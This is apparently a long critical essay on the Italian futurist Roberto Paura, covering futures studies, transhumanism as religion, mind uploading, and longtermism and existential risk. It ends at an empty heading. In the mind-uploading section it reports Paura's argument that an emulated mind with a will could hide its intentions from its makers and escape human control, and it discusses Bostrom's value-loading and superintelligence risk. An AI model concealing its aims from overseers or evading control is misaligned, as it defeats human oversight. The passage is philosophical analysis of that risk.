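# Roberto Paura on existential risk, transhumanism and the future of AI

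## Roberto Paura, the Italian Institute for the Future and futures studies

Roberto Paura (born 1986) is an Italian science and culture journalist who writes about how societies imagine their future and who gets to shape it. He is president of the Italian Institute for the Future in Naples and edits its journal, *Futuri* ("Futures"). The institute works in futures studies, the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Practitioners do not assume that they can predict one fixed future. Paura's writing includes a survey of Italian transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and death through technology, the book *Occupare il futuro* ("Occupying the Future"), and essays on artificial intelligence.

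Paura studied international relations and physics. *Roberto Paura*, a short 2017 biography on the website of the Stazione Zoologica, a marine research institute in Naples, describes them as a doctoral student in Perugia, funded by Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics. They had also worked for the Città della Scienza, the Naples science centre, and edited a series of popular science books.

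The fullest account of how Paura came to futures studies is iGuzzini's *All possible futures* (2023), an interview on the website of a lighting company. Paura put it down partly to temperament, as they dislike over-specialising and were then finishing a history degree without considering themselves a historian, a physicist or a political scientist. They also credited their work in science journalism, which put them in touch with experts in many fields and left them with the impression that the future was an urgent topic that hardly anyone studied. Paura then came across futures studies through the very few Italians who were working on it in the early 2010s, and decided to try to relaunch it.

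### From futurology to futures studies

When iGuzzini's interviewer called the field futurology, Paura corrected the term. Futurology, Paura said, rests on a naive belief that a foreseeable future exists "out there", so its practitioners study only probable futures. About fifty years ago, researchers also began studying possible and preferable futures, and how all three depend on one another.

To study probable futures, researchers extend historical data series, build predictive indices or run a Delphi survey, in which selected experts estimate how likely an event is and how much it would matter. To see what else might happen, they scan a wide range of sources for emerging trends and for "wild cards", surprises with large effects. They build scenarios last, and may use them to describe the single most probable future, to set out several possible ones, or to choose a preferable one and work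 out what to do about it today. Governments and companies mostly encounter futures studies as foresight, its practical use through scenarios and trend analysis. Anticipation is a broader term that means using ideas about the future to decide what to do now.

Glenn and Florescu (2018), in *Lo Stato del Futuro 19.1* ("The State of the Future"), report the International Monetary Fund's estimate that the world economy would grow by 3.5% in 2017 and 3.6% in 2018. They subtract population growth of 1.11% from the 2017 figure to get a 2.39% rise in income per head. This is a forecast rather than a set of scenarios because it gives a single path, and readers can use later statistics to work out how far off it was.

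For work and technology in 2050, the book has three scenarios instead. They come from the Millennium Project, a worldwide network of futures researchers, which built them by consulting more than 450 futurists and specialists through a continuously updated online Delphi. Mara Di Berardo's summary in *Futuri* sets out how they diverge:

- In the first, things go on much as now. Governments without long-term strategies end up with high joblessness, and giant corporations often outgrow government control.
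- In the second, governments fail to foresee the effects of artificial intelligence and have no plan when joblessness explodes in 2030. By 2050 power lies with a mixture of states, corporations, militias and organised crime.
- In the third, governments saw the change coming, studied how to run a universal basic income and encouraged self-employment. People work to realise themselves, and the culture of having a job fades.

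The three scenarios differ largely in what governments do, which makes them usable. In the preface to the Italian edition, Eleonora Barbieri Masini and Di Berardo write that nobody can say "tomorrow will be", only "tomorrow will be, if…". The network's national branches then held workshops to look for measures over five, fifteen and thirty-five years that would bring about the best outcome. Participants at the first Italian workshop, in Milan in July 2016, expected Italian families to absorb the social cost of unemployment for fifteen years. After that, they thought, the state could pay a basic income using money recovered from tax evasion and savings from new technology.

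This flexibility makes scenarios hard to evaluate, because at least one of the three will probably seem half right whatever the world looks like in 2050. The better test is whether they changed anyone's decisions, but that is much harder to establish than an error in a growth rate.

Prediction has a longer history in the field than Paura's correction to the interviewer might suggest. In *About the history of Futures Studies*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Futures Studies*, Paura (2024) says it is hard to determine when the discipline began, but dates it to the early 20th century, when the prediction of the future and visions of the future, previously separate objects of study, started to converge. Paura traces the study of prediction in a direct line from 19th-century positivism, the school that wanted to study society with the methods of natural science, to the futurology of the mid-20th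 century.

Modern futures studies grew out of a break with that futurology. Paura bases the break on a philosophical point, that past and future do not exist in the same way. A historian can be wrong about past events because they happened, but next century's events do not yet exist, so a researcher cannot discover them in the same sense, however good the data. By Paura's account, the predictive strand still keeps resurfacing, even after postmodern critics questioned the field's assumptions and other scholars began to ask which futures people ought to want.

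It resurfaces in the 2023 interview, where Paura told iGuzzini that the typically exponential development of technology "allows us to predict the enormous impact it will have on society", a claim a futurologist could have made in 1965. In a smaller mismatch, the interview traces futures studies to the Club of Rome's work on the limits to growth in the 1970s, while the chapter goes back two generations further. The two accounts are compatible if the interview is about the modern discipline and the chapter is about its precursors.

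According to Paura's chapter, futures studies acquired its institutions in the 1960s and 1970s, and the main trend from the 1980s was the rise of the professional futurist. Paura links this rise to corporate management and to shorter time horizons. The Club of Rome's 1972 simulations ran to 2100, whereas companies seldom look more than ten years ahead. Paura warns that professionalisation could revive the old quarrel between positivists and declinists, who expect civilisation to decay.

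### The institute and its network

Paura founded the Italian Institute for the Future in 2013. *Italian Institute for the Future*, a short notice on the online forum Edgeryders, describes it as the first Italian centre for futures studies. Masini had already taught the subject at the Gregorian University in Rome, so it is probably fairer to say that the institute relaunched futures studies in Italy.

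Paura told iGuzzini that the institute's purpose was to broaden the national debate on the great challenges of the future. It would strengthen people's "capacity for the future" by teaching citizens, young people, businesses and public bodies about long-term global trends and giving them tools to change what is coming or soften its worst effects. Paura credits this aim to the American writer Alvin Toffler, who wanted to democratise debate about the future so that people would be less shocked when it arrived.

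The Italian Institute for the Future does research, writes scenarios and runs many events. Its website has a guide to twenty global megatrends, the slow, large-scale changes that most scenarios start from. The institute also runs a Center for European Futures, which publishes research papers on the European Union and international politics and by 2023 was preparing its third yearly special issue of *Futuri*. The institute and the European Movement Albania used a European Union grant to produce a handbook on the digital skills that young people need to take part in public life.

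One of the institute's two recurring partnerships is with the Millennium Project, whose reports it publishes in Italian. Paura helped to translate the 2018 volume and edited it with Di Berardo, who co-chairs the network's Italian branch. The two organisations also collaborate on conferences in Naples. The theme for September 2023, as announced in The Millennium Project's *"Futuri (Im)possibili" Italian Conference* (2023), was the growing difficulty of imagining alternative futures. The 2025 theme, "Closed Future / Open Futures", was a case against deterministic visions. That conference had more than a hundred speakers, 18 panels and four workshops, according to The Millennium Project's *Futures Studies Conference 2025 in Italy* (2025). At the final workshop, participants discussed what the institute's newly formed foundation should do next.

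The other partner is ASviS, the Italian Alliance for Sustainable Development, of which the institute is a member. Since 2016 ASviS has brought together Italian organisations that promote the United Nations' development goals for 2030. ASviS and the University of Catania set up a course on foresight and sustainability. Its programme, Scuola Superiore di Catania's *Scuola "Futuri e Sostenibilità"* (2025) ("School of Futures and Sustainability"), lists the institute for the session on inequality. The session's theme was that gaps between countries had narrowed while those between the richest and poorest parts of the population were widening.

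Paura also helped found the Association of Italian Futurists (AFI). These futurists are scholars and consultants who work on the future, and they are unrelated to the art movement. Italian futurists met in Trento in 2017 and Bologna in 2018, and had formed the association by their third meeting, in Rome in May 2019. Di Berardo (2019) counted 101 registered participants and 14 parallel sessions in Rome, one of them on the posthuman. Paura sat on the board and helped choose the papers. The president was Roberto Poli, who teaches social forecasting at the University of Trento. AFI still met yearly in 2024, when Associazione Futuristi Italiani's *Salute e benessere* (2024) ("Health and Wellbeing") announced a conference within the ASviS festival.

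The same few people appear throughout. Poli's *CV breve* ("Short CV") lists Poli as editor of the 2024 handbook to which Paura contributed the history chapter. Di Berardo sat on AFI's board with Paura, edits translations for the institute and writes regularly for *Futuri*. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small and doesn't count against the work. But recognition from within Italian futures studies is weak evidence for Paura's views on transhumanism or AI, because critics of those views work in other disciplines.

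The network was still active in 2026. Futures4Europe (2026) listed a speaker from the University of Bologna and the institute's foundation, speaking on physics education and collective images of the future. In June, Paura joined Di Berardo and the scholar Roland Benedikter at a summit in Bolzano to discuss how people's relationship with the future had changed in ten years. According to Eurac Research's *Futures Summit South Tyrol 2026* (2026), the three concluded that political and social resistance grows as soon as a transformation becomes concrete, and that it is idealistic to think persuasion alone will change a community.

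### *Futuri* and its subjects

*Futuri* covers a wider range of subjects than its origins suggest. The ninth issue, from 2017, grew largely out of a Naples conference on the quality of life in 2030, and its contributors wrote about demography, automated work, eating habits and the cities of the future. The issue also includes a short story and pieces on self-driving cars, personalised medicine and post-truth politics. Paura wrote the editorial and, with two co-authors, an article on algorithms, online platforms and blockchain in finance.

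Paura's editorial *Una road-map per il 2030* ("A Road Map for 2030") is representative of his work as an editor. He tells readers to forget flying cars and Moon colonies, which people have been promising for sixty years, because 2030 is "practically the day after tomorrow". He focuses instead on bigger cities, older populations, mass migration, extreme weather, unemployment caused by technology, and democracies in crisis. He thinks these matters are too important to leave to ministry experts, and he wants citizens to take an active part in changing course, not just learn about them.

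Issue 20, from 2023, is closer to a journal of international politics. Half a dozen contributors wrote on populism, the radical right, Hungary and migration between Morocco and Spain. Chabert's *NATO looking up* examined what NATO's dependence on satellites means for its security, from the alliance's 2019 space policy to Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons. Later articles covered basic income, tourism, neurotheology and whether ChatGPT would shrink the white-collar workforce. Di Berardo, the sociologist Carolina Facioni and Paura contributed an exploratory study of futures studies in Italy.

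References to fiction are common. In issue 21, from 2024, Minervini interviewed the Naples roboticist Bruno Siciliano in *Robotica umanità* ("Robotic Humanity") and used the manga *Ghost in the Shell*, in which surgeons put a human brain into a robot body, to ask where biomedical robotics was heading. Siciliano talked about exoskeletons for warehouse workers and a silkworm-like robot for colonoscopies. Siciliano said the most frightening future was one in which people can no longer distinguish themselves from machines, but also found it fascinating.

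Most of the developments covered in these issues could do serious damage without endangering the human species. Paura's later writing also covers larger-scale harms, for which researchers have two terms. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, which need not threaten human survival. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, a definition close to the one in *Our final century?*, an introductory text on the Effective Altruism Forum. An essay in the Italian magazine Quaderni d'Altri Tempi uses the term more broadly to include the collapse of technological civilisation, which would meet the stricter definition only if humanity could never recover.

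## Transhumanism as a religion and the problem of copying a mind, 2015–2019

Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Some of its members want much longer lives in healthier bodies. Others want to leave the body altogether through mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a mind to a computer by copying the workings of the brain. Many also expect a technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine or merged human-machine intelligence takes over progress and nobody can foresee the future. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea, expects it between 2040 and 2045.

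Paura surveyed Italian transhumanists in 2015 and later wrote two papers about the movement. In *Singularity believers and the new utopia of transhumanism* (2016), Paura argued that transhumanism is a modern utopia and perhaps a new religion. In *A Rapture of the Nerds?* (2019), Paura took its promise of immortality more literally and asked whether a copied mind would be alive and whether Christians could accept that kind of afterlife.

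### The singularity and the end of times

Paura bases his comparison of transhumanism with religion on several resemblances. Advocates of the singularity define it as the point beyond which nobody can foresee the future, much as Christians hold that nobody now living can describe the New Jerusalem that follows the last judgement. Kurzweil also gives a date for the singularity, a habit Paura associates with American evangelical preaching about the end of the world. Paura compares supporters of cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature until medicine can revive it, to the dead in the Eucharistic prayer, who "have fallen asleep in the hope of the resurrection".

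Transhumanism also has a cosmology, which Paura traces to Russian cosmism. The philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903) believed that people would one day control every atom and could then reassemble everyone who had ever lived. They would need spaceships, because over thousands of years the atoms of the dead would scatter into space. Fyodorov's best-known supporter, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, became a pioneer of spaceflight. The physicist Giulio Prisco, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, founded a group called the Turing Church on the similar hope that our descendants will stop the universe from running down, become like gods and bring back the dead.

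Paura calls the agreement between Fyodorov and Kurzweil self-evident, since Kurzweil also expects the universe to fill with intelligence and "wake up". This similarity doesn't show that Fyodorov influenced Kurzweil, though cosmism did inspire the Turing Church. In *Il culto della singolarità* ("The Cult of the Singularity"), Campa (2018) points to a more immediate source for Kurzweil's ideas, a Unitarian upbringing in which he spent six months on each religion before moving to the next.

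Much of the rest of the 2016 paper is a report of other critics, and they do not all make the same charge:

- Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher, likened the transhumanist future to the medieval Land of Cockaigne, where food rains from the sky and nobody dies. Hauskeller called the singularity "the final utopia" but did not interpret it theologically.
- Joel Dinerstein, a scholar of American culture, argued that believers in progress had turned Christian redemption into "the future". Dinerstein also complained that older utopians wanted to reform society, whereas transhumanists want to enhance individuals, which would mostly mean health and mobility for the upper classes.
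- Erik Davis, who writes on technology and myth, saw a likeness to Gnosticism, the ancient current whose followers thought of the flesh as a prison for the soul.
- The physicist Richard Jones heard echoes of Joachim of Fiore, a medieval preacher who expected a coming age of the spirit on earth. What the two have in common, for Jones, is the conviction that history is bound to get there.

Max More, one of the movement's founders, accepts some of this ancestry and calls the alchemists "proto-transhumanists", but denies that transhumanism is a religion. More prefers "eupraxsofia", the secular humanist Paul Kurtz's word for a non-religious philosophy of life that rejects faith and the supernatural. More adds that transhumanists aim to improve humanity before the individual. Paura answers with Dinerstein's remark that better technology does not by itself produce a better society. Dinerstein made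 that remark in 2006, seven years before More's essay came out in 2013, so it was not a reply to More, and it does not address whether transhumanism is a religion.

Whether More is right depends on what counts as a religion. Campa (2026), in *Transumanesimo e religioni* ("Transhumanism and Religions"), sets out the two usual definitions. The substantive definition requires belief in some transcendent or superhuman reality. Belief in Prisco's future gods might qualify, but belief in brain scans and very large computers would not. The functional definition depends on a belief's social and symbolic role in a community, so even Auguste Comte's godless Religion of Humanity counts. Paura never picks a definition, but he leans towards the functional one in emphasizing the promise to defeat death.

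Campa is a sociologist and a long-standing member of transhumanist networks, but agrees with much of this. Campa cites Paura's 2016 paper and argues that the singularity's slide into religion did not happen by chance. The biologist Julian Huxley, who gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense, wanted to found a religion on science. In a printed dialogue with Bill Gates, Kurzweil said that "we need a new religion", and when Gates asked whether it had a God, Kurzweil answered, "Not yet". These statements are better evidence than any likeness to the last judgement, because the believers themselves describe the project as religious. But they are evidence about believers in the singularity, and Campa points out that a transhumanist doesn't have to believe in it.

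### The survey of Italian transhumanists

Paura surveyed members of Italy's three main transhumanist groups. Of those who replied, 75% agreed strongly or fairly strongly that religions are the main obstacle to techno-scientific development. Even so, 68% believed that someone would find a way to prevent biological death within their own lifetimes, and about as many expected that the contents of a mind could be transferred to an artificial medium in the foreseeable future. 59% supported preserving their body or brain at death or as death approached. Paura concluded that people who deeply distrust religion hold "authentic dogmas of faith" of their own.

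Paura did not state in the 2016 paper how many people answered the survey behind the 68% figure or how they were recruited. He referred readers to an article in the fifth issue of *Futuri* for the survey itself.

The World Transhumanist Association polled its members three times in the same decade as the movement took shape, and Campa reports those figures in full:

| Year | Replies | Response rate | Secular | Religious or spiritual |
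|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 606 | 26% | 64% | 26% |
| 2005 | 586 | 36% | 62% | 24% |
| 2007 | 760 | 20% | 64% | 31% |

A quarter to a third of these members thought of themselves as religious or spiritual, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that transhumanism is a substitute faith invented by unbelievers. The Italian groups may have been more hostile to religion than the worldwide membership. A Buddhist, for example, could also agree that religions hold back science.

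Campa also says that only a minority sought technological immortality, and that most early members wanted a radically longer life. The association's 2003 FAQ warned that living for ever might be impossible. Paura's figure for uploading is evidence against Campa's view, at least for Italy. Neither claim is easy to weigh, since Campa relies here on years in the movement rather than on a count, and admits that an insider may be biased.

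Paura thinks such confident predictions amount to religious faith, because most scientists are deeply sceptical about ending ageing, uploading minds and reviving frozen people, and because transhumanists draw their certainty from one another's books. If that is right, transhumanists are overconfident, but plenty of people are overconfident about technology without being religious. It would help to know what transhumanists do when the evidence goes against them. Someone who expects a cure for ageing by 2060 has simply made a bad forecast if they give up the idea when the research fails, but has something closer to a faith if they postpone the date every time. Paura does not report having asked about this.

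The cryonics figure is the weakest of the three as evidence of dogma. A person might put the chance of revival at one in a hundred and still prefer cryonics to burial, which offers no chance. The average respondent to the international polls of 2003 and 2005 was in their early thirties. If the Italians were about as young, the 68% who answered "within my lifetime" were allowing about fifty years for the science, which is optimistic but hardly the same as a religious expectation of the end times.

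Some Italian transhumanists also objected to prophecy. Stefano Vaj told Guerra in *Transhumanism and Futurism of the Will* that he wanted a futurism of the will, not a "weather forecast", and that Kurzweil's talk of inevitable progress discouraged people from acting. He thought transhumanists should describe what might happen if people want it, which is close to the Italian futures researchers' "tomorrow will be, if…". But Vaj was partly complaining about fellow transhumanists, which supports Paura's view that some of them were making prophecies.

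### Whether a copy of a person is that person

By 2019 Paura had moved from what transhumanists believe to whether it could work. The main opponent is the American physicist Frank Tipler, who expects a computer at the end of time to bring everyone back. Tipler calls this end state the Omega Point, a name borrowed from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. As Paura presents it, the argument runs as follows:

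1. Human consciousness is essentially information, so a powerful enough computer can run it.
2. In a perfect simulation, the copied people would match real people in every respect and would have no way of telling that they were copies.
3. By Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles, things that nobody can distinguish in any way are identical.
4. A perfect copy of me, with my memories, is therefore alive just as I am, and continues my life. A computer that recovered everybody's information could give everybody eternal life.

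The third step is too weak to support this conclusion. Leibniz's principle covers all of a thing's properties, and a copy made billions of years after my death differs from me in place, time and origin. Suppose also that the computer runs two copies. If each of them is me, then each is the other, yet an operator could switch one off and leave the other running. Tipler could fall back on the view that only the pattern's survival matters, whether or not the copy is strictly the same person. That view is respectable, but it does not follow from Leibniz's principle.

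Campa reports that even transhumanists who think uploading is technically possible argue about this problem, and that they usually shorten the objection to "that wouldn't be you." Paura scarcely uses this objection, though it would have led him to much the same conclusion without requiring him to predict how a copy would behave.

Paura argues that a perfect copy of a mind would need not only to reason but also to feel empathy, share ethical values with others and have a will of its own. He illustrates the last point with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that therapists use with elderly patients and children. Paro responds to its name, seems happy when someone strokes it and cries when someone treats it badly, and patients do benefit from its company. But it cannot go beyond its programming or surprise anyone. A cat can frustrate its owner by licking its fur instead of playing, and for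 Paura this shows that it has a will.

Paura argues that a copy without a will is a puppet that repeats what its programmers put into it. A copy with a will can hide its intentions from the people who made it, so he argues that it may escape human control and replace us. Neither copy gives a dying person what the transhumanists promised.

Writers sympathetic to these technologies had described the prospect of human replacement before Paura did. The economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by emulated minds, in which humans might be endangered or extinct. The physicist Max Tegmark quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of humanity as an aged parent that quietly fades away while its artificial children make their fortunes. To Paura, Tegmark seemed fairly comfortable with this picture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States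 fell from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the 1950s once machines could do their work.

### Loading human values

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how people might survive the arrival of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. According to Paura, Bostrom thinks growing an artificial intelligence from a "seed" is safer than copying a brain. People could guide the seed's development, but engineers might copy a brain by brute force without understanding it, and the copy might then develop aims that differ from ours.

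The remedy is to load shared human values into the machine. An ordinary program would need "happiness" expressed in code, which nobody knows how to do. An emulated brain may offer a shortcut, since engineers could strengthen the mental states that correspond to a community's main values.

Paura replies that shared values change. People considered slavery normal until the 19th century, most of the West shared racist beliefs for much of the 20th, and eugenics and the death penalty have at times been widely accepted. Our descendants may reject the idea that humans matter more than other species. Machines loaded with the common values of 1800 would have defended slavery. Paura therefore thinks the emulations would have to learn and choose values for themselves, which brings back the original danger, because they may choose values unlike ours.

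This is a good objection to loading a fixed list of values, but Paura moves too quickly from it to a machine that chooses freely. There are other options between values that never change and values chosen from nothing. People changed their minds about slavery through argument, testimony and political struggle, and engineers could try to give a machine some starting values and a similar ability to revise them. The machine might still revise them in a direction that no human would follow, and "good revision" is probably as hard to write in code as "happiness".

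An emulated brain that faithfully copies a person would start with that person's values, including any willingness the person had to change them.

### "Never really alive" and "a new species"

The same point weakens Paura's larger argument. He writes that self-conscious emulations with intentions of their own would become "totally different from the original". A perfect copy is identical to the original at the moment of copying. It might well diverge later, because it could run faster than a brain, exist in a thousand versions and have no body to feed. These would be good reasons for alarm, but they have nothing to do with having a will. Having a will of its own does not make an emulation a new species, any more than it makes a child one when its parents cannot control it.

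The puppet half of the argument depends on evidence about the wrong kind of machine. Earlier in the paper, Paura explains a distinction that Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg drew in 2008. A simulation imitates what a system does, while an emulation imitates the internal causes that make the system do it. Paro is a simulation, since its designers imitated the outward behaviour of a pet. An emulated cat would contain whatever it is that makes a cat ignore its owner. Paura even says that programmed imitations have nothing to do with genuine emulation, and if so, Paro's limits cannot show that uploaded people would be puppets. (Unpredictability is a poor test of will in any case, as dice would pass it.)

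Paura reports another possibility besides the puppet and the rebel. Bostrom suggests that owners could reset their emulated workers at the end of each day, so that they forget what has happened to them and never revolt. Such a worker would be a slave, with some self-awareness but no freedom, and the objection to making one is moral rather than technical.

In his conclusion, Paura then moves from one possibility to the other. He first says that emulations with a will would be a new species with little interest in merging with ours. In the next paragraph, he says that the inhabitants of the virtual world "would never be really alive", and that the intelligence that outlives us will be a false one that repeats a program for ever. Both statements can be true if they apply to different kinds of machine. But a species with a will of its own passes the test that Paro failed, so by Paura's own standard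 it would be alive. The claim that transhumanism leads only to a false intelligence therefore depends on a further premise, that nobody will ever build an emulation with a will. Paura raises this as something to consider and supports it partly with the "uncanny valley", the revulsion that people feel towards near-perfect imitations of humans. That revulsion might put off buyers, but it would not make such an emulation impossible to build.

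Paura's argument still supports a more modest conclusion. The buyer of immortality wants a mind that is fully its own person and a guarantee that it will be harmless, and Paura gives good reasons to doubt that anyone could provide both.

Paura's theological conclusion depends on the preceding arguments. Many Catholic theologians hold that the coming Kingdom will transform this universe rather than replace it, and a transhumanist might say something similar. Christians also expect the resurrection of the body, and Tipler can offer a simulated body with simulated senses in a simulated world. The two hopes might be compatible if the people in that world were truly alive, but Paura concludes that they would not be. He adds objections that only a believer will share: God made human beings in the divine image, so they are not raw material for improvement, and nobody can rise again without dying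 first. He ends with the Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann, who holds that earthly utopias are right to reject the present order of evil and death but need trust in God's promise to complete them.

### Floridi, Bostrom and the fear of the singularity

Paura's treatment of Bostrom changed between the two papers. In 2016 he criticized the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had divided thinkers on artificial intelligence into "Singularitians" and "AItheists". Floridi put Bostrom in one "Church of the Singularity" with Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and said that its aim was to ensure that the singularity either does not happen or benefits humanity. Paura thought this was confused, because Gates, Hawking and Musk feared the singularity, whereas transhumanists supported it and would never act to prevent it.

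Paura was right that hoping for an event is different from dreading it, but the word "never" was a mistake. *Superintelligence*, which one of the movement's founders had published two years earlier, explained at length how such a machine could wipe out humanity. Floridi had also written "either", and anyone who wants a singularity has good reason to try to make it benign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Campa lists among the drafters of the movement's first question-and-answer document, later worked on this problem.

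In 2019 Paura noted that Bostrom had distanced himself from transhumanism because of the existential risks of superintelligence. The remark Paura quotes, from an interview with the journalist Mark O'Connell, is narrower. Bostrom complained of "so much cheerleading of technology" among transhumanists and rejected the belief that progress will turn out well if people leave it alone. Paura did not return to Floridi's grouping, which now looked much less confused.

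Paura had also come to see transhumanism as more important. They now described it as the mainstream philosophy of technological solutionists (Evgeny Morozov's term for people who treat social and political problems as technical ones) and expected it to become very popular because it offers an afterlife without the transcendental parts of religion. In 2016 Paura had objected that transhumanists borrowed their hopes from Christianity, but by 2019 they objected that trying to fulfil those hopes might end the human species.

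## Occupare il futuro, existential risk and longtermism, 2019–2023

Paura (2019), in *Interpretare il futuro?* ("Interpreting the Future?"), reviewed three books about how the human future might go wrong: *On the Future* by the British astronomer Martin Rees, *The Shock of the Anthropocene* by the French historians Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, and *Four Futures* by the American writer Peter Frase. The books' answer to the title's question is that interpreting the future is not enough and people must transform it, which adapts Karl Marx's remark about philosophers and the world.

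Rees accepts that technology has given most people longer lives, better health and more schooling. But he doubts that humanity has progressed morally, because a billion very poor people live alongside the thousand richest, and states that could end this poverty have not done so. He fears climate change, nuclear war, bioterrorism, experiments that run out of control and a superintelligence that ends human life. He proposes a revised precautionary principle, firm regulation of research and a society that looks further ahead. Without these remedies, he expects scientists to produce another Manhattan Project.

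Bonneuil and Fressoz show that earlier generations already had warnings. In 1819 a commission was investigating pollution from steam engines, and in 1832 Charles Babbage wrote that these engines constantly gave off gases harmful to animal life. Nineteenth-century authors also worried about running out of coal. According to the two historians, economists later treated the economy as a circulation of money that could grow without physical limits, while those in power contained the scientific warnings and social protests. This finding is awkward for anyone who runs an institute for the future, because it suggests that people ignored the warnings they had.

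Frase builds four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether the economy will have abundance or scarcity and whether society will be equal or hierarchical. Abundance with equality gives communism like that of *Star Trek*, where machines make whatever anyone needs. Abundance with hierarchy gives "rentism", in which the owners of intellectual property charge everyone else for using it. Scarcity with equality gives a frugal socialism. Scarcity with hierarchy gives "exterminism", in which the rich withdraw to fortified cities or into orbit and leave everyone else to die out.

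Paura reads all three books as saying that the future looks darker because people have resigned themselves to living through it passively. The books blame "turbocapitalism" for environmental destruction, inequality and the existential risks of technology. Rees's example of nuclear weapons fits that last claim badly, because rivalry between states explains them better than rivalry between companies. The Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme, and the Soviet Union built the same bomb without a capitalist economy.

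### *Occupare il futuro*

Paura (2022) developed the call to transform the future at book length in *Occupare il futuro*. The book begins with the question of whether a science could know future events as historians try to know past ones. Isaac Asimov imagined such a science, psychohistory, in the *Foundation* novels, where mathematicians forecast the fate of a galactic empire from the behaviour of enormous populations. Paura traces the influence of this idea on economists, political scientists, military strategists and cyberneticians (who study control and feedback). Societies are too complex, and human powers of prediction too limited, for psychohistory to work. Paura's objection to futurology also applies to it, since there is no fixed future to predict.

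Asimov built one of the difficulties into his stories, where the forecasts hold only as long as the population doesn't know about them. Real forecasters of disaster, by contrast, usually publish their warnings so that people will act on them, and if people do, the forecast turns out false.

Paura recounts the history of forecasting and the scenarios of global risk that futures researchers have explored, then proposes using the same tools to imagine new possibilities. For Paura, occupying the future means recovering the ability to aspire to one radically different from the present. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai has written about a similar "capacity to aspire". According to Pietrabissa and Poli's *Promuovere l'alfabetizzazione ai futuri* ("Promoting Futures Literacy", 2025), Appadurai found that some social classes have much less of this capacity than others, and regarded its lack as a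 central part of extreme poverty.

The verb "occupy" also has a political side. In *L'egemonia della tecnica e la speranza della magia* ("The Hegemony of Technique and the Hope of Magic"), Paura (2021) contrasted the slogan of protesters at the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa, "another world is possible", with the neoliberal "there is no alternative". In 2023, Paura told iGuzzini that the large technology companies sought to "colonise the future". Paura distinguished techno-optimists, who expect technology to solve every human problem in the long run, from techno-realists, who distrust that promise because of the power it gives to a few companies. Paura identified as a techno-realist, but not as a Luddite.

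### Musk and the longtermists

The best-known of these would-be colonisers is Elon Musk. Paura's *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* ("The Problem with Elon Musk and with Longtermism"), from April 2023, reviews a critical book on Musk by the journalist Fabio Chiusi, and Paura agrees with much of it. He recalls that in 2015 Musk was a welcome change from executives who made money from advertising and personal data. Musk promised efficient batteries, electric cars, reusable rockets and a base on Mars. After the pandemic conspiracy theories, the ambiguous support for Donald Trump and the purchase of Twitter, Paura concluded that Musk cared less about the future than about imposing one particular vision of it.

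Chiusi calls Musk a technological solutionist, in Morozov's sense. Paura agrees, but thinks this alone would make Musk just one more Californian industrialist. Both writers think Musk stands out because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Many longtermists come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources.

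Chiusi complains that this outlook lets Musk call for rules on artificial intelligence while staying out of the debate on the European Union's AI law and ignoring campaigns against biometric surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. Paura adds that Musk cares more about a spare planet than about governments' efforts to cut emissions, and attributes this to longtermism. The link is looser than Paura suggests, because a colony on Mars would be a poor defence against a hostile superintelligence, which many longtermists consider the greatest danger. It might save the species from an asteroid, but most longtermists consider that a minor danger.

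### The asteroid and the climate

Paura first reports that longtermism puts asteroids ahead of climate change, then says the ranking is less clear-cut. Critics often object to this ranking, which rests on the idea that an asteroid could kill everyone and climate change probably could not. But William MacAskill, whose *What We Owe the Future* (2022) Paura calls the manifesto of longtermism, writes at length in favour of decarbonisation. Paura also cites Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of an existential catastrophe from climate change, against 1 in 150 million for an extinction-level asteroid impact, so on these figures the climate catastrophe is 150,000 times as likely.

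The two figures measure different things, however. Ord gives 1 in 150 million as an upper limit on the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any asteroid or comet at about 1 in 1 million, which makes the comparable climate risk about 1,000 times the asteroid risk. This still supports Paura's argument, since a longtermist who accepts Ord's numbers has no reason to rank asteroids above the climate unless asteroids are vastly cheaper to deal with.

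Paura also correctly reports Ord's estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 10, which is a hundred times his estimate for climate change. The complaint about Ord's ranking is much stronger when it is about AI instead of the asteroid, because Ord does rank a danger that nobody has yet observed far above one that is already killing people. Both numbers are also judgements, not measured frequencies.

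The asteroid objection rests on a more general rule, which Paura attributes to MacAskill, that preventing a disaster that would kill 100% of humanity must always come before preventing one that would kill 99%. The comparison comes from Derek Parfit, who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first might rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time.

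That claim is about how bad the outcomes are, which isn't enough to decide what to work on. Suppose that extinction is a hundred times as bad as the death of 99% of humanity. If the lesser disaster is a thousand times as likely and just as easy to prevent, a longtermist should work on it first. The word "always" is defensible only if extinction is so much worse that its probability hardly matters. Some longtermists come close to this view. Paura mentions Nick Bostrom's calculations of the immense number of future people who might never live. With numbers that large, a tiny change in the risk of extinction can outweigh almost anything.

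### Torres's objection and a longtermist's answer

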